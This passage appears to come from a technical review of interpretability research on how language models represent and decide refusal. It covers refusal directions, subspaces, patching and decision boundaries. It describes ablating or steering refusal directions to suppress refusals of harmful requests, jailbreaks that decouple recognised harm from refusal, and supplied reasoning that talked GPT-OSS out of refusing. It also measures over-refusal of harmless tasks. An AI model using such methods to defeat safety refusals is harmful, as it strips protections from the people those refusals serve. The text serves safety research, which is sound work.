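Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but the toy model suggests a weaker conclusion. In its original form, u and v are fully independent, and ablating both lowers the total further than ablating one, yet refusal still depends only on that total. The experiments are therefore good evidence that refusal has several inputs, but they do not show whether those inputs are combined into a single decision. The search may also have missed mechanisms because, as the researchers acknowledge, it trained every direction towards the same target replies.

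### How many directions suffice

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably induces it when added and suppresses it when ablated. Each extra dimension should strengthen control over the behaviour up to that number, and add little or nothing beyond it.

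Steering dimensionality measures something different from the dimension of a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one direction at a time to see how wide a range of directions would work individually. Wang and colleagues ablated a whole subspace at once, so with two directions they removed everything that lies in a plane. If ablating one direction is enough, the steering dimensionality is one, even if many other directions would also have worked. The toy model, for example, has a two-dimensional cone but a steering dimensionality of one.

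Wang and colleagues used three statistical methods to build subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a trial as successful only if the reply changed as intended and was coherent. For refusals that come from safety training, one dimension was enough. Adding more dimensions made the subspace almost no better at inducing refusal, and ablating that one dimension suppressed refusal of harmful requests even when the prompt also told the model to refuse them.

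All three methods gave effective directions in Qwen, and all but principal component analysis did in Llama. Principal component analysis looks for the main ways in which examples vary around their average. It begins by subtracting the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which is the difference-in-means itself, so its failure in Llama is not very surprising.

This result is in some tension with Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, in which the same Llama model still refused about half of the harmful requests. The two studies used different prompts and different interventions, and no direct comparison has shown which difference matters.

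Wang and colleagues also studied instructed refusals, in which the prompt pairs an ordinary question, such as one about nuclear fission and fusion, with an instruction to refuse everything. Even five dimensions did not reliably control these refusals. In Llama, adding directions worked about as well with three dimensions as with five, but ablation did not stop the refusals. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but damaged the generated text. In both models, the subspaces found from safety refusals had little effect on instructed refusals.

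This does not prove that ordered refusal has six or more dimensions. The researchers extracted these subspaces from the ends of finished replies, comparing refusals with helpful answers, so the activations may reflect the text of a finished refusal more than what causes a model to refuse. Ordered refusal could also depend on the general ability to follow instructions, and any ablation strong enough to remove that ability would probably damage other behaviour, as it did in Qwen. Still, the result is consistent with the effect of system prompts on Llama 2 after ablation, which also suggested that instructions can cause refusal through another mechanism.

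### How many kinds of refusal there are

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Some categories concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. In others, the request is too incomplete to answer, asks for something the model cannot do, or treats the model as a person with a body and a past. If all refusals used one direction, the 11 directions should be nearly the same.

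In Gemma 2 9B, typical cosines between the directions for different refusal categories were 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. The lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and a test set designed to provoke over-refusal. These differences are larger than the variation from prompt sampling, since directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. The safety categories formed one group, and the categories about incomplete or impossible requests formed another.

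A cosine of 0.5 means the categories share a good deal, because an activation in this model has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Part of the similarity comes from the method, since Joad and colleagues subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts for ten of the 11 directions.

When they added the directions at high strength, the differences hardly showed in the refusal rates. In Gemma, every direction made the model refuse roughly nine in ten or more of both harmful and harmless requests. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, because any of the directions buys more refusal at nearly the same price in over-refusal. The comparison is less impressive at this end of the range, where a model that refuses nearly everything will look the same whichever direction produced the effect.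 (At moderate strengths the directions are easier to tell apart, and their curves bear on the question of gradual pressure.)

The effects of ablation were much less uniform. The unmodified Gemma model had refused all the requests in the seven categories related to safety or over-refusal, and ablating one safety direction cut those refusals to between 0% and 15%. In the other four categories, between 34% and 45% of refusals remained. Something other than that direction evidently contributes to refusals of unanswerable requests.

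In a separate test on a mixed set of requests, no direction from a single category stopped more than about 14% of Gemma's refusals. Directions built from all 11 categories stopped 46% on average, which Joad and colleagues take as a sign that the categories share a common core. But the choice of prompts mattered at least as much as the range of categories. Of two directions computed from the same number of prompts in the same safety dataset, one stopped 2% of refusals and the other 76%. A failed ablation may therefore result more from a poor estimate of the direction than from a separate mechanism.

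The toy model can reproduce the contrast between adding and ablating, because several directions can each be enough to cause refusal without any of them being necessary. If harmful requests sit at (5, 5), adding 5 to either number makes the model refuse a harmless request, but ablating either one alone in a harmful request leaves a total of 5, so the model still refuses.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

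Prompts about poisons and prompts about missing attachments differ in much more than the kind of refusal they elicit, which weakens comparisons across categories. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by writing prompts in matched sets of four. In each set, one request was impossible to answer because it concerned something fictional or unsupported, and another was inappropriate because it concerned something real and sensitive. Each of these two requests had a close counterpart that the model should answer. For example, all four prompts in a set might ask how to find a phone number and differ only in whose number it is.

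They kept the 213 sets on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended. Three models were standard releases, and three were versions they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They subtracted the activations for each answerable prompt from those for its refused counterpart, which gave one direction for knowledge-based refusal and one for safety-based refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, higher than most of the cosines between safety and non-safety categories in the data of Joad and colleagues. Matching the prompts may have raised the cosine by removing differences unrelated to refusal, but the studies also used different models and definitions.

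Transfer between the two kinds of refusal was uneven. A probe that Son and colleagues trained to separate safety refusals from their counterparts also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The knowledge probe was the more accurate of the two on its own kind of prompt, so poor training does not explain its poor transfer. Its classifications seem to have depended on cues that safety refusals lack, such as signs that a name is unfamiliar.

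Son and colleagues then examined where in the network the two kinds of refusal diverge. They took the part of the knowledge direction that the two kinds did not share at the last layer, and measured the projection of each kind onto it at every earlier layer. Both projections stayed near zero through most of the network and separated sharply near the end. The shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the directions contrasted words about availability with words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then supplies the reason.

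The evidence for a shared component and for late differences in wording is stronger than the evidence for that order of events. The gap between the probes was present from early layers, so the network distinguishes the two kinds of request in some form well before the last layers. A direction taken from the end of the network will also tend to reflect whatever matters for choosing words, but this is less of a concern because Son and colleagues repeated the measurement with directions from other layers and still found that the separation was concentrated late.

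### Over-refusal as a separate kind

An over-refusal looks the same to the user as a justified refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B using ordinary tasks that contained alarming text, such as a request to translate a sentence about making a toxic gas. The direction from answered to wrongly refused tasks had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests.

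Wrongly refused translations were close to other translations, and wrongly refused sentiment analysis requests were close to others of that type, rather than all being grouped in a single refusal region. Ablating the usual refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but reduced over-refusal by less. A task-dependent intervention eliminated over-refusal and disturbed justified refusals less.

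Maskey and colleagues also found that wrongly refused requests varied along more dimensions than refused harmful requests. This is weaker evidence for a complex mechanism, because prompts that mix several tasks with alarming content will vary in many ways whether or not the model refuses them.

Joad and colleagues found an even wider separation in Gemma. They compared two directions that both start from harmless prompts the model answered. One runs to harmless prompts it refused, and the other to harmful prompts it refused. The cosine between them was about 0.10, but it should have been much higher if both directions mainly measured refusal. The usual refusal direction apparently reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless content more than the contrast between refusing and answering.

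### How a model refuses

The 11 directions in Gemma produced similar refusal rates but different refusals. Joad and colleagues asked the model how to steal money from an old lady. When they added a safety direction, the model warned about crime. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it did not understand. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, it said that it was not a person and could not act in the world.

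The researchers classified the replies to 25 harmful requests per direction. In Gemma, two of the directions about what a model is or can do produced refusals that cited inability every time, while all seven directions related to safety or over-refusal produced mostly safety refusals. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model, for example, adding the direction for humanising requests most often produced an ordinary safety refusal.

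The topic of the prompts could have caused these differences, so Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal, then recomputed the directions. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Turning safety prompts into vague requests had no such effect (14 before and 11 after). The directions partly reflect the reason for refusing, but the influence of a request's topic and harmfulness is hard to remove.

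Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions had in common. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, which here held 16,384. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that were active more often for refused prompts than for answered ones. At each of three layers, any two lists shared at least 731 features. They describe a reusable core and a tail of specialised features for things like harassment or requests to transcribe audio. Lists of 1,000 are long enough to include features with little to do with refusal, so the size of the core is uncertain. Adding only the ten strongest features from any one category raised refusal in Gemma.

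Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, isolated the effect on wording by using requests that the model already refuses. They computed one direction for harmful requests and another for questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. The cosine between the two was 0.252 in Gemma 2 9B. They added increasing amounts of a harm direction to the questions about the model and counted words about danger and illegality.

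| Strength of the added harm direction | Safety words per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 |

Random directions of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it stopped introducing itself as an AI assistant and began warning that the information could harm people. The reverse experiment, which added the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests, had a much smaller effect. It raised the rate of phrases like "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

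Khindkar and Povarova also removed groups of features. Removing those aligned with harm cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing those aligned with questions about the model cut refusals of such questions from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. The drop to 35% is partly due to how they counted refusals. When a judge model rated the replies by what they disclosed, it found little change, because the tested model had mostly switched from formal refusals to polite evasions.

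The study used only ten prompts per category to find the directions and ten for each point in the table. Within those limits, it shows a quantity that rises gradually and gradually changes the wording of a refusal. It can't show whether the decision to refuse is graded, because the model was already refusing every prompt.

### Whether straight directions are enough

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) questioned the assumption in all of these studies that straight lines and flat subspaces are the right tools. They recorded activations for harmful and harmless instructions in six models with at most about 3 billion parameters, and compressed them into simple maps using three methods. Principal component analysis can only rotate and flatten the cloud of points, while t-SNE and UMAP can bend and stretch it to keep neighbouring points together.

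Hildebrandt and colleagues scored each map on a scale where 0 means the two groups overlap completely and −1 means they separate very cleanly. The best scores were between −0.40 and −0.51 for the flat maps and between −0.65 and −0.89 for UMAP. Some of the bent maps also split harmful instructions into smaller clusters. They concluded that refusal is non-linear and multidimensional.

The clusters within the harmful instructions fit the evidence for several kinds of refusal, but the main conclusion does not follow from the scores. Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP are good at separating groups, even when a straight line would also separate them. The instructions also came from two datasets, so differences in style could contribute to the separation. Hildebrandt and colleagues grouped the points by whether the instruction was harmful and made no interventions, so the maps do not show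 what controls refusal. The maps are also poor evidence for a switch, because t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances and a gap between clusters on the map may not exist in the model.

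## What the refusal decision responds to, and when it becomes fixed

Most searches for a refusal direction compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. The two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so a direction that separates them could track either. Harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses can help show which of the two the direction tracks.

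### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds of mismatch and measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the template markers that follow it. Attention can carry the whole request to either token, but the researchers had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the markers were missing. This suggests that refusal sometimes forms only at the markers.

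At each token, they found the centre of the refused harmful requests and the centre of the answered harmless ones, then checked which centre the mismatched requests were closer to.

| Mismatched requests | Closer centre at the last token of the request | Closer centre at the last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

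Activations at the end of the request grouped by harm, while those at the end of the markers grouped by what the model went on to do. The researchers also tested neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the request showed the harm pattern in every model.

Zhao and colleagues noted that the model might misclassify the mismatched requests, which would weaken this evidence. If the model represented an answered harmful request as harmless by the last marker, the activations there would group in the same way even if they tracked only harm.

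The researchers therefore steered the models with a harm direction taken from the last token of the request and a refusal direction taken from the last marker. In Llama 2 the cosine between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not use refusal rates to distinguish them. To make recognising harm and refusing produce different words, they added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

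| Request | Usual answer | Intervention | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Add the harm direction | Certainly |
| Making a cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harm direction | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

Both times, the harm direction changed the answer as a change in registered harm would. The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model would answer "No" whether the refusal direction left the registered harm unchanged or pushed the model towards negative words. The last row is more useful because a direction that raised the registered harm should have kept the answer at "Certainly", but the refusal direction changed it to "No".

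A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the "refusal direction" is named for its effect, which is to bring out words with a refusing meaning, and that this may be shallower than true refusal. But when Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from a Llama 3 model, it could still repeat a refusal sentence on request, which fits poorly with that explanation. Perhaps adding a large amount of the direction affects word choice, while removing it affects something earlier.

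### Registering harm and still complying

A model registers harm only in the sense that its activation at the end of the request lies on the harmful side. Some jailbreak prompts left that activation on the harmful side but moved the activation at the last marker to the side of answered requests. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues trained models further to accept harmful instructions, refusal reversed but the harm signal barely changed.

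A classifier built on this unused signal, Qwen2's harm activations, was right on 75% of jailbreak prompts that rely on persuasion. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, was right on 17.8%.

A model can therefore fail to refuse in two ways that look the same in its output. The harm signal may be missing, or it may be present without leading to a refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that the first problem calls for better safety data and the second for repairing the link between the signal and the refusal. The paper tried to tell the two apart in its own experiments with a probe, but withdrew the attempt because the probe was not reliable enough. *HARC* (2026) tries to repair the link with training that couples the harm and refusal directions.

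### Doubts about the separation

The steering result has not held up in every test. Reblitz-Richardson first found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a companion paper on measurement errors, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), he reran the Llama test on 100 items and added 20 random directions of the same length. The harm direction flipped no answers at either of two strengths and moved every answer towards "safe". The random directions flipped many answers, with a 95th percentile of 61% at the lower strength and 83% at the higher. Most answers were already close to flipping, so almost any disturbance could flip them. He did not repeat the Qwen test, and Zhao and colleagues used different models, so their result may still hold. But a count of flipped answers is weak evidence without a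 comparison to random directions.

A low cosine is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied models under a jailbreak that supplies the opening of the reply, and compared refusals with answers while holding harm fixed. The resulting refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of 0.06, yet it predicted refusal hardly better than the harm direction did. Given one refused and one answered request, it ranked them correctly 64.8% of the time, against 64.0%. Adding the refusal direction did not restore refusal at any strength tested.

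A full linear probe on the same activations scored about 0.85, and the researchers conclude that the decision is spread over many directions. But a linear probe also scores each activation by its projection on one direction, so the result shows that averaging missed the best direction for prediction. The failed steering is better evidence for their claim.

Comparisons that hold harm fixed don't all agree either. Joad and colleagues used a reference direction from harmless requests the model answered to harmful requests it refused. The direction from answered to refused harmful requests had a cosine of 0.68 with that reference, so much of the usual refusal direction remains when both sets of requests are harmful. The direction from answered to refused harmless requests had a cosine of 0.39 with it.

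*Knowing without Acting* (2026) also separates recognising harm from carrying out a refusal. Adding its "execution axis" to one set of harmless everyday instructions raised refusals from 0% to 96% in Llama 3.1, but only to 42% in Mistral 7B and 18% in Qwen2.5. The researchers call the axis a functional switch. The jump in Llama is large, but like other experiments that add a direction at full strength, this one did not test refusal rates at intermediate strengths.

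### How interchange patching works

Adding a direction can push a network into states that no prompt produces. Interchange patching partly avoids this by using activations from a real request. Reblitz-Richardson used it to study what refusal depends on.

1. Choose two requests that are worded alike but differ in harm. One might ask for help embezzling an employer's money and the other for help managing that money honestly.
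2. Run the honest request and save the activations of the component under study.
3. Run the embezzlement request, put the saved activations in place of the component's own, and let the rest of the network carry on.
4. Compare the projection on the refusal direction with its value in an unaltered run.

If the projection falls, the component carried something refusal depends on. The experiment also works in reverse, when harmful content is inserted into the run of the harmless request.

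A partial patch swaps only some dimensions of the activation:

x′ = x + P(s − x)

Here x is the activation in the current run, s is the saved one, and P keeps only the part that lies in the chosen dimensions. In the toy model where refusal depends on the total of u and v, suppose the harmful request is at (5, 5) and its harmless counterpart is at (2, 1). A full patch lowers the total from 10 to 3, a change of 7. Swapping only u gives (2, 5), which lowers the total to 7, a change of 3. The transfer is the partial effect divided by the full effect, here 3/7 or about 0.43, so u accounts for about 43% of the difference between the two totals.

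A simpler version swaps a single component and checks whether the reply changes. Maskey and colleagues replaced one attention head's output at the last token of a refused prompt with the same head's output from an answered prompt. The best heads turned 3 of 49 over-refusals into answers, and none of the 15 heads they list changed any of the 10 refusals of harmful requests. Single heads evidently have little effect, which is consistent with the finding that dozens of heads contribute to refusal in OLMo-3.

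Patching has also made it harder to assign harm to one token and refusal to another. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) used patching on two 3-billion-parameter models and found that refusal formed most actively at the token just after the key phrase in the request, before the template markers began.

### Where the refusal direction comes from

The developer of OLMo-3 released copies of the model from many stages of training, so Reblitz-Richardson could check whether pretraining had already produced the refusal direction. He computed a precursor direction in the base model from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Its cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction was 0.155.

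The cosine is low but not zero. Random directions that varied in the same way as the model's activations mostly gave cosines below 0.070. Estimates from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise does not explain the low value. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across the last 13 pretraining checkpoints he measured.

For comparison, he tracked directions that separate morally loaded from neutral text, taken from short stories, fables and everyday statements. The cosine similarity between these directions and their fully trained form rose from 0.869 early in pretraining to 0.999 at the end. Comparing this 0.999 with the 0.155, he concludes that refusal is largely a product of post-training, while moral content is inherited from pretraining.

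However, the two numbers cover different stretches of training. The 0.999 measures stability within pretraining. The refusal precursor was also stable during that period, and its cosine with its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0. Post-training lowered the moral figure to 0.757, so the fairer comparison is 0.757 against 0.155, which is still a wide gap.

Other models show a similar contrast. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the refusal direction differed between base and post-trained models, while the truthfulness direction stayed very similar. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse in three different ways, and each way moved the refusal direction away from the base model's.

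This can be true even though Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts in base models already lined up with the chat model's refusal direction. Suppose the vector from harmless to harmful prompts in a base model is (10, 1.57) and the chat model's refusal direction is (0, 1). The cosine between them is only 0.155, but harmful prompts still project 1.57 further along the refusal direction. If prompts within each group vary by much less than 1.57 along that direction, it separates the groups cleanly. Post-training could have made refusal depend on a minor part of an existing contrast between harmful and harmless prompts.

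### A narrow channel before the reply

Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal at a control token near the end of the prompt, where the template hands over to the model's answer. He estimated how many dimensions the activations there really use, with a measure called the participation ratio:

PR = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

The variances are measured along the main perpendicular directions in which the activations differ from prompt to prompt. If the variance is 1 in each of four directions and 0 in all others, the ratio is 4²/4 = 4. If it is 9 in one direction and 1 in another, the ratio is 10²/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variance is in one direction.

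The ratio was 14.7 in OLMo-3 7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B, 10.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B. In the three models with measurements for tokens inside the request, the ratio at those tokens was 2.6 to 9.4 times higher. Some narrowing at the control token is unsurprising, since that token is the same for every prompt while the words in requests differ.

Finding a channel of 8 to 15 dimensions does not show that refusal is a switch, because the measure does not test whether activations fall into two clusters or spread evenly along those dimensions. The narrowness also makes a common test, the overlap between directions, unreliable. In OLMo-3, directions known to carry moral content overlapped less with the model's other moral directions at this token than random directions could (0.40 to 0.47, against 0.557). A small overlap between refusal and moral content at this token would therefore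 not be evidence that the two are unrelated, which is one reason for using patching instead.

### What refusal responds to in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson patched increasingly large parts of OLMo-3's moral content between matched requests, from the single direction along which moral and neutral texts differ most up to 16 directions. For each number of directions, he recorded the transfer for two projections, one on the refusal direction and one on a direction for approving or disapproving moral judgements. The refusal figures pool 42 pairs of requests.

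| Moral directions patched | Transfer for refusal | Transfer for moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Refusal transfer levelled off after three directions, while judgement transfer kept rising. Random directions transferred almost nothing, however many were patched. Patching only the harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, so the broader moral content added nothing to refusal beyond harm. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and not on most of what the model can use to judge right and wrong.

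The first half of that conclusion is too strong. If harm alone transfers a third of the full effect on refusal between matched requests, about two thirds comes from something else, which the moral directions do not explain. It might come from other aspects of harm that one direction misses, or from differences in topic and wording that remained after careful matching.

The second half depends on a gap that the sample was too small to measure precisely. A related estimate of the difference between the two transfers was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and he calculated that settling it would take about 140 pairs. The levelling-off is more secure, because the interval for the refusal transfer at 16 directions, 0.13 to 0.41, lies wholly below 0.66. An initial run of 23 pairs showed the same shape as the pooled data, though the 19 pairs added later were inconclusive alone. The judgement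 figures come from pairs common to both runs, so the added pairs did not retest them.

One ablation suggests that judgement and refusal are not fully separate even in OLMo-3. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the moral-judgement direction at one layer, the model refused 74 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. No request went from refused to answered, and removing five random directions changed nothing. Either moral judgement feeds into refusal, or this direction happens to lie near the mechanism that controls refusal.

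The sweep measured an internal projection rather than replies, partly because OLMo-3 refuses few requests when they differ mainly in intent. On a series of requests from innocent to plainly criminal, it refused no more than about 17% of the requests at any level.

### Other models respond to different things

In Llama 3.1, by contrast, refusal seems to draw on broad moral content. At layer 12 of 32, moral content transferred 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement, while the harm direction alone gave 0.59. This would explain why removing Llama's refusal direction also damaged its moral judgement. OLMo-3's figures at the same layer were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, so the gap between refusal and judgement differs less between the two models than the sweep would suggest.

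In Qwen2.5, refusal transfer reached 0.54, above the 0.38 for harm alone, but Reblitz-Richardson had only 19 pairs and could not tell whether it was lower than transfer for judgement. For GPT-OSS-20B he had only correlations. The model's refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977 at the end of the user's request, but they came from overlapping sets of requests, which makes a high value almost inevitable. During the chain of thought, the similarity was 0.49.

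He left out the patching test for GPT-OSS because the test assumes that a small set of directions controls refusal, and his failed ablations in that model had cast doubt on that assumption.

### When the decision becomes fixed

Patching can also show at which layer a decision becomes fixed. If swapping in harmless content at layer 10 lowers refusal and the same swap at layer 20 has no effect, the later layers no longer depend on that content. Reblitz-Richardson calls this commitment. He tested each of the three ordinary chat models with swaps that added harmful content and swaps that removed it. For GPT-OSS, he altered the chain of thought and examined the replies.

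| Model | When refusal stops responding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early, before layer 16 of 32 | Removing harmful content lowers refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at 16 |
| OLMo-3 7B | At or after layer 16 of 32 | Removing harmful content still lowers refusal at layer 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Not yet at layer 14 of 28 | Adding and removing both work |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not before the chain of thought | Reasoning text changed replies in both directions |

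Commitment in this sense is weaker than a latch. It means that the network has finished using some information, which happens in any calculation, whether the output is yes or no or a number that varies smoothly. Early commitment in Llama therefore isn't evidence by itself that refusal is a switch.

For a while there seemed to be better evidence. At layer 16, adding harmful content to Llama raised the refusal projection by 0.142, while removing it lowered the projection by only 0.014, which was indistinguishable from nothing. Reblitz-Richardson summarised such differences as

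A = (|effect of adding| − |effect of removing|) / (|effect of adding| + |effect of removing|)

which is 1 if only adding works, 0 if both work equally and −1 if only removing works. Llama's value was (0.142 − 0.014)/(0.142 + 0.014) = 0.82, and OLMo-3's was −0.20. Llama's refusal looked like a ratchet that harm could turn on and nothing could turn off.

The ratchet disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson measured both models at layer 12. Llama's value fell from 0.82 to −0.28, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.03, and OLMo-3's was −0.54. At that layer, removing harmful content worked at least as well as adding it. He withdrew the original claim and treats the 0.82 as an artefact of measuring after Llama's decision was already fixed.

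Adding harmful content at layer 16 still worked, so the explanation that Llama had simply finished deciding by then is incomplete. These tests used 36 pairs of requests that Llama refused about half the time, so the projection had room to move both ways. A one-way effect late in the network remains possible, though the interval around the 0.82 ran from 0.19 to 0.98. The size of the earlier effect is also uncertain, since two measurements of removal at layer 12 gave −0.11 and −0.57.

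The evidence for a latch is weaker in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. Changing the content still affected refusal in both models at the middle layers tested, and in Qwen2.5 removing harm had about four times the effect of adding it (−2.70 against 0.68). However, a switch could flip in a later layer, and these figures are averages, which can hide a switch.

Nguyen and colleagues swapped the whole residual stream, one layer at a time, and found the largest effects on refusal in the late layers of all three of their models, including a Llama 3.1. This is compatible with the decision being fixed early, because a late activation already contains the decision and a full swap copies it.

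Khindkar and Povarova removed only harm-related features in Gemma 2 9B. This did almost nothing to refusals of harmful requests at layer 9 but had a clear effect at layer 20. At layer 31 it also changed the replies from statements such as "I cannot" to warnings that the request was dangerous, so the late layers seem to control at least some of the wording.

### A refusal that reasoning can reverse

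GPT-OSS-20B writes a chain of thought before it answers, which gives the decision more time to change. Reblitz-Richardson supplied part of that reasoning himself. When the supplied reasoning treated harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all 7 requests that it would otherwise have answered. When the reasoning defended harmful requests, the model answered 6 of 10 that it would otherwise have refused, and 5 of the same 10 in a repeat.

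An earlier attempt at the second test changed none of 7 refusals, but that sample is too small to show that the decision can only move towards refusal, since the true rate of reversal could still be as high as about 43%. The model also refused these requests almost every time. If its tendency to refuse was far above the threshold, a modest push could have weakened it without changing the reply, and the decision would have looked fixed. Reblitz-Richardson found the reversals only when he tried a series of increasingly strong arguments.

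The same model, GPT-OSS, also comes close to a switch in how consistently it refuses. A search for harmful requests that it refused only some of the time found hardly any, with 5.6% of the items in the middle range. Either a graded quantity with a sharp threshold or a switch that flips both ways would produce roughly this kind of abrupt but reversible behaviour.

An internal measurement might have separated those two, and at first it seemed to. As the arguments grew stronger, the projection on the refusal direction moved steadily towards compliance. About one random direction in five moved just as far, however, so the movement may only reflect the new text. The test also never took a push away to see whether the old behaviour returned. It added an opposing argument, and that argument stayed in the context while the model answered. (Experiments that follow refusal through the chain of thought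 token by token can say more about this.)

Of the three models compared, the two whose refusal seems to depend mainly on harm, OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS, commit late or reversibly, and the one that draws on broad moral content commits early. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the range of content that refusal depends on may predict how reversible the decision is. He offers this as a hypothesis because the models also differ in developer, size, vocabulary and whether they were trained to reason, and any of these differences could produce the same ordering. Only OLMo-3's place in that ordering is supported by the full causal test. A cleaner test would train one copy of a base model to reason before answering and another to answer directly, then compare when each commits.

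## How far harmful requests lie from the boundary

A refusal may be easy to reverse because the model was already close to answering. Researchers often picture this closeness as distance in activation space, where a boundary separates the activations that lead to refusal, called the refusal region, from those that lead to answers. An activation's margin is how far it can move before the model changes from refusing to answering. If harmful requests have wide margins, small disturbances shouldn't matter much, whether refusal is a switch or a graded quantity.

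### Calculating the distance

The usual way to estimate a boundary is with a linear probe, which gives each activation x a score:

score = w·x + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts get positive scores and harmless ones get negative scores. The boundary is where the score is zero, and an activation's distance from it is

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

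On the graph paper, refused prompts averaged (5, 5) and answered ones (2, 1). A boundary halfway between them has w = (3, 4) and b = −22.5. The refused average has a score of 15 + 20 − 22.5 = 12.5. Dividing by the length of w, which is 5, gives a distance of 2.5 from the boundary.

Steering by α along a direction v changes the score by α(w·v), so how far the refused average has to move to reach the boundary depends on v.

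| Steering direction v | w·v | Amount needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.8), straight at the boundary | −5 | 2.5 |
| (−1, 0), at an angle | −3 | About 4.2 |
| (0.8, −0.6), parallel to the boundary | 0 | Never reaches it |

A vector made for an unrelated purpose can move a harmful request across the boundary if w·v is even slightly negative and the push is large enough. Requests also start at different distances from the boundary. A request at (4, 3) has a score of only 1.5, so a push of 1 along (−1, 0) lowers its score to −1.5 and moves it across. The same push leaves the average of the refused requests well inside, at 9.5.

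### A classifier's line and the model's behaviour

The calculation is only useful if w describes what the model itself responds to, and a probe may have learned something else.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious from benign prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets but often fell sharply on other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 99.4% accurate on data like its training data but classified only 7.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, as harmful. The probe's boundary is unlikely to match the model's refusal boundary, since the same model refused most harmful requests in Reblitz-Richardson's tests.

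The researchers then rewrote malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had mostly learned how malicious prompts in those datasets were worded.

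Researchers can find the model's own boundary only by moving an activation and watching the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this with ordinary text in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moving an activation in small steps from one prompt's position to another's. For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained networks had almost none. The regions where the output barely changed resemble the basins that Finlayson and colleagues found.

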